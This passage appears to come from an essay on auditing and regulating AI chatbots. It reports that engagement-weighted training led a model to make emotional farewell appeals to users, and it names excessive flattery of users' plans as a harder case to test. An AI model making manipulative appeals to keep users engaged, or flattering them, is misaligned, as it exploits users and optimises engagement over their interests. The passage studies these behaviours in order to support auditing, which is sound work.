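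A company's records could provide better evidence of what caused a reply than the reply itself. In Meta's trial of heart reactions, researchers could connect "Bye! Sending Love!" to the training signal because the habit appeared when they gave hearts too much weight. An auditor could test farewell appeals the same way, by training otherwise identical models with different weights on engagement. If appeals became more frequent as the weight rose, this would be strong evidence that engagement training encouraged them, even though nobody could explain why the model wrote a particular one. Such tests are expensive, and a company is unlikely to allow them unless a court or regulator insists.

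Lawmakers can avoid the question by regulating what the product does. China's rule on leaving does this, and an inspector can check compliance by saying goodbye and seeing whether the service stops. Flattery is harder to test for, because showing that praise for a business plan is excessive requires judging how good the plan is.
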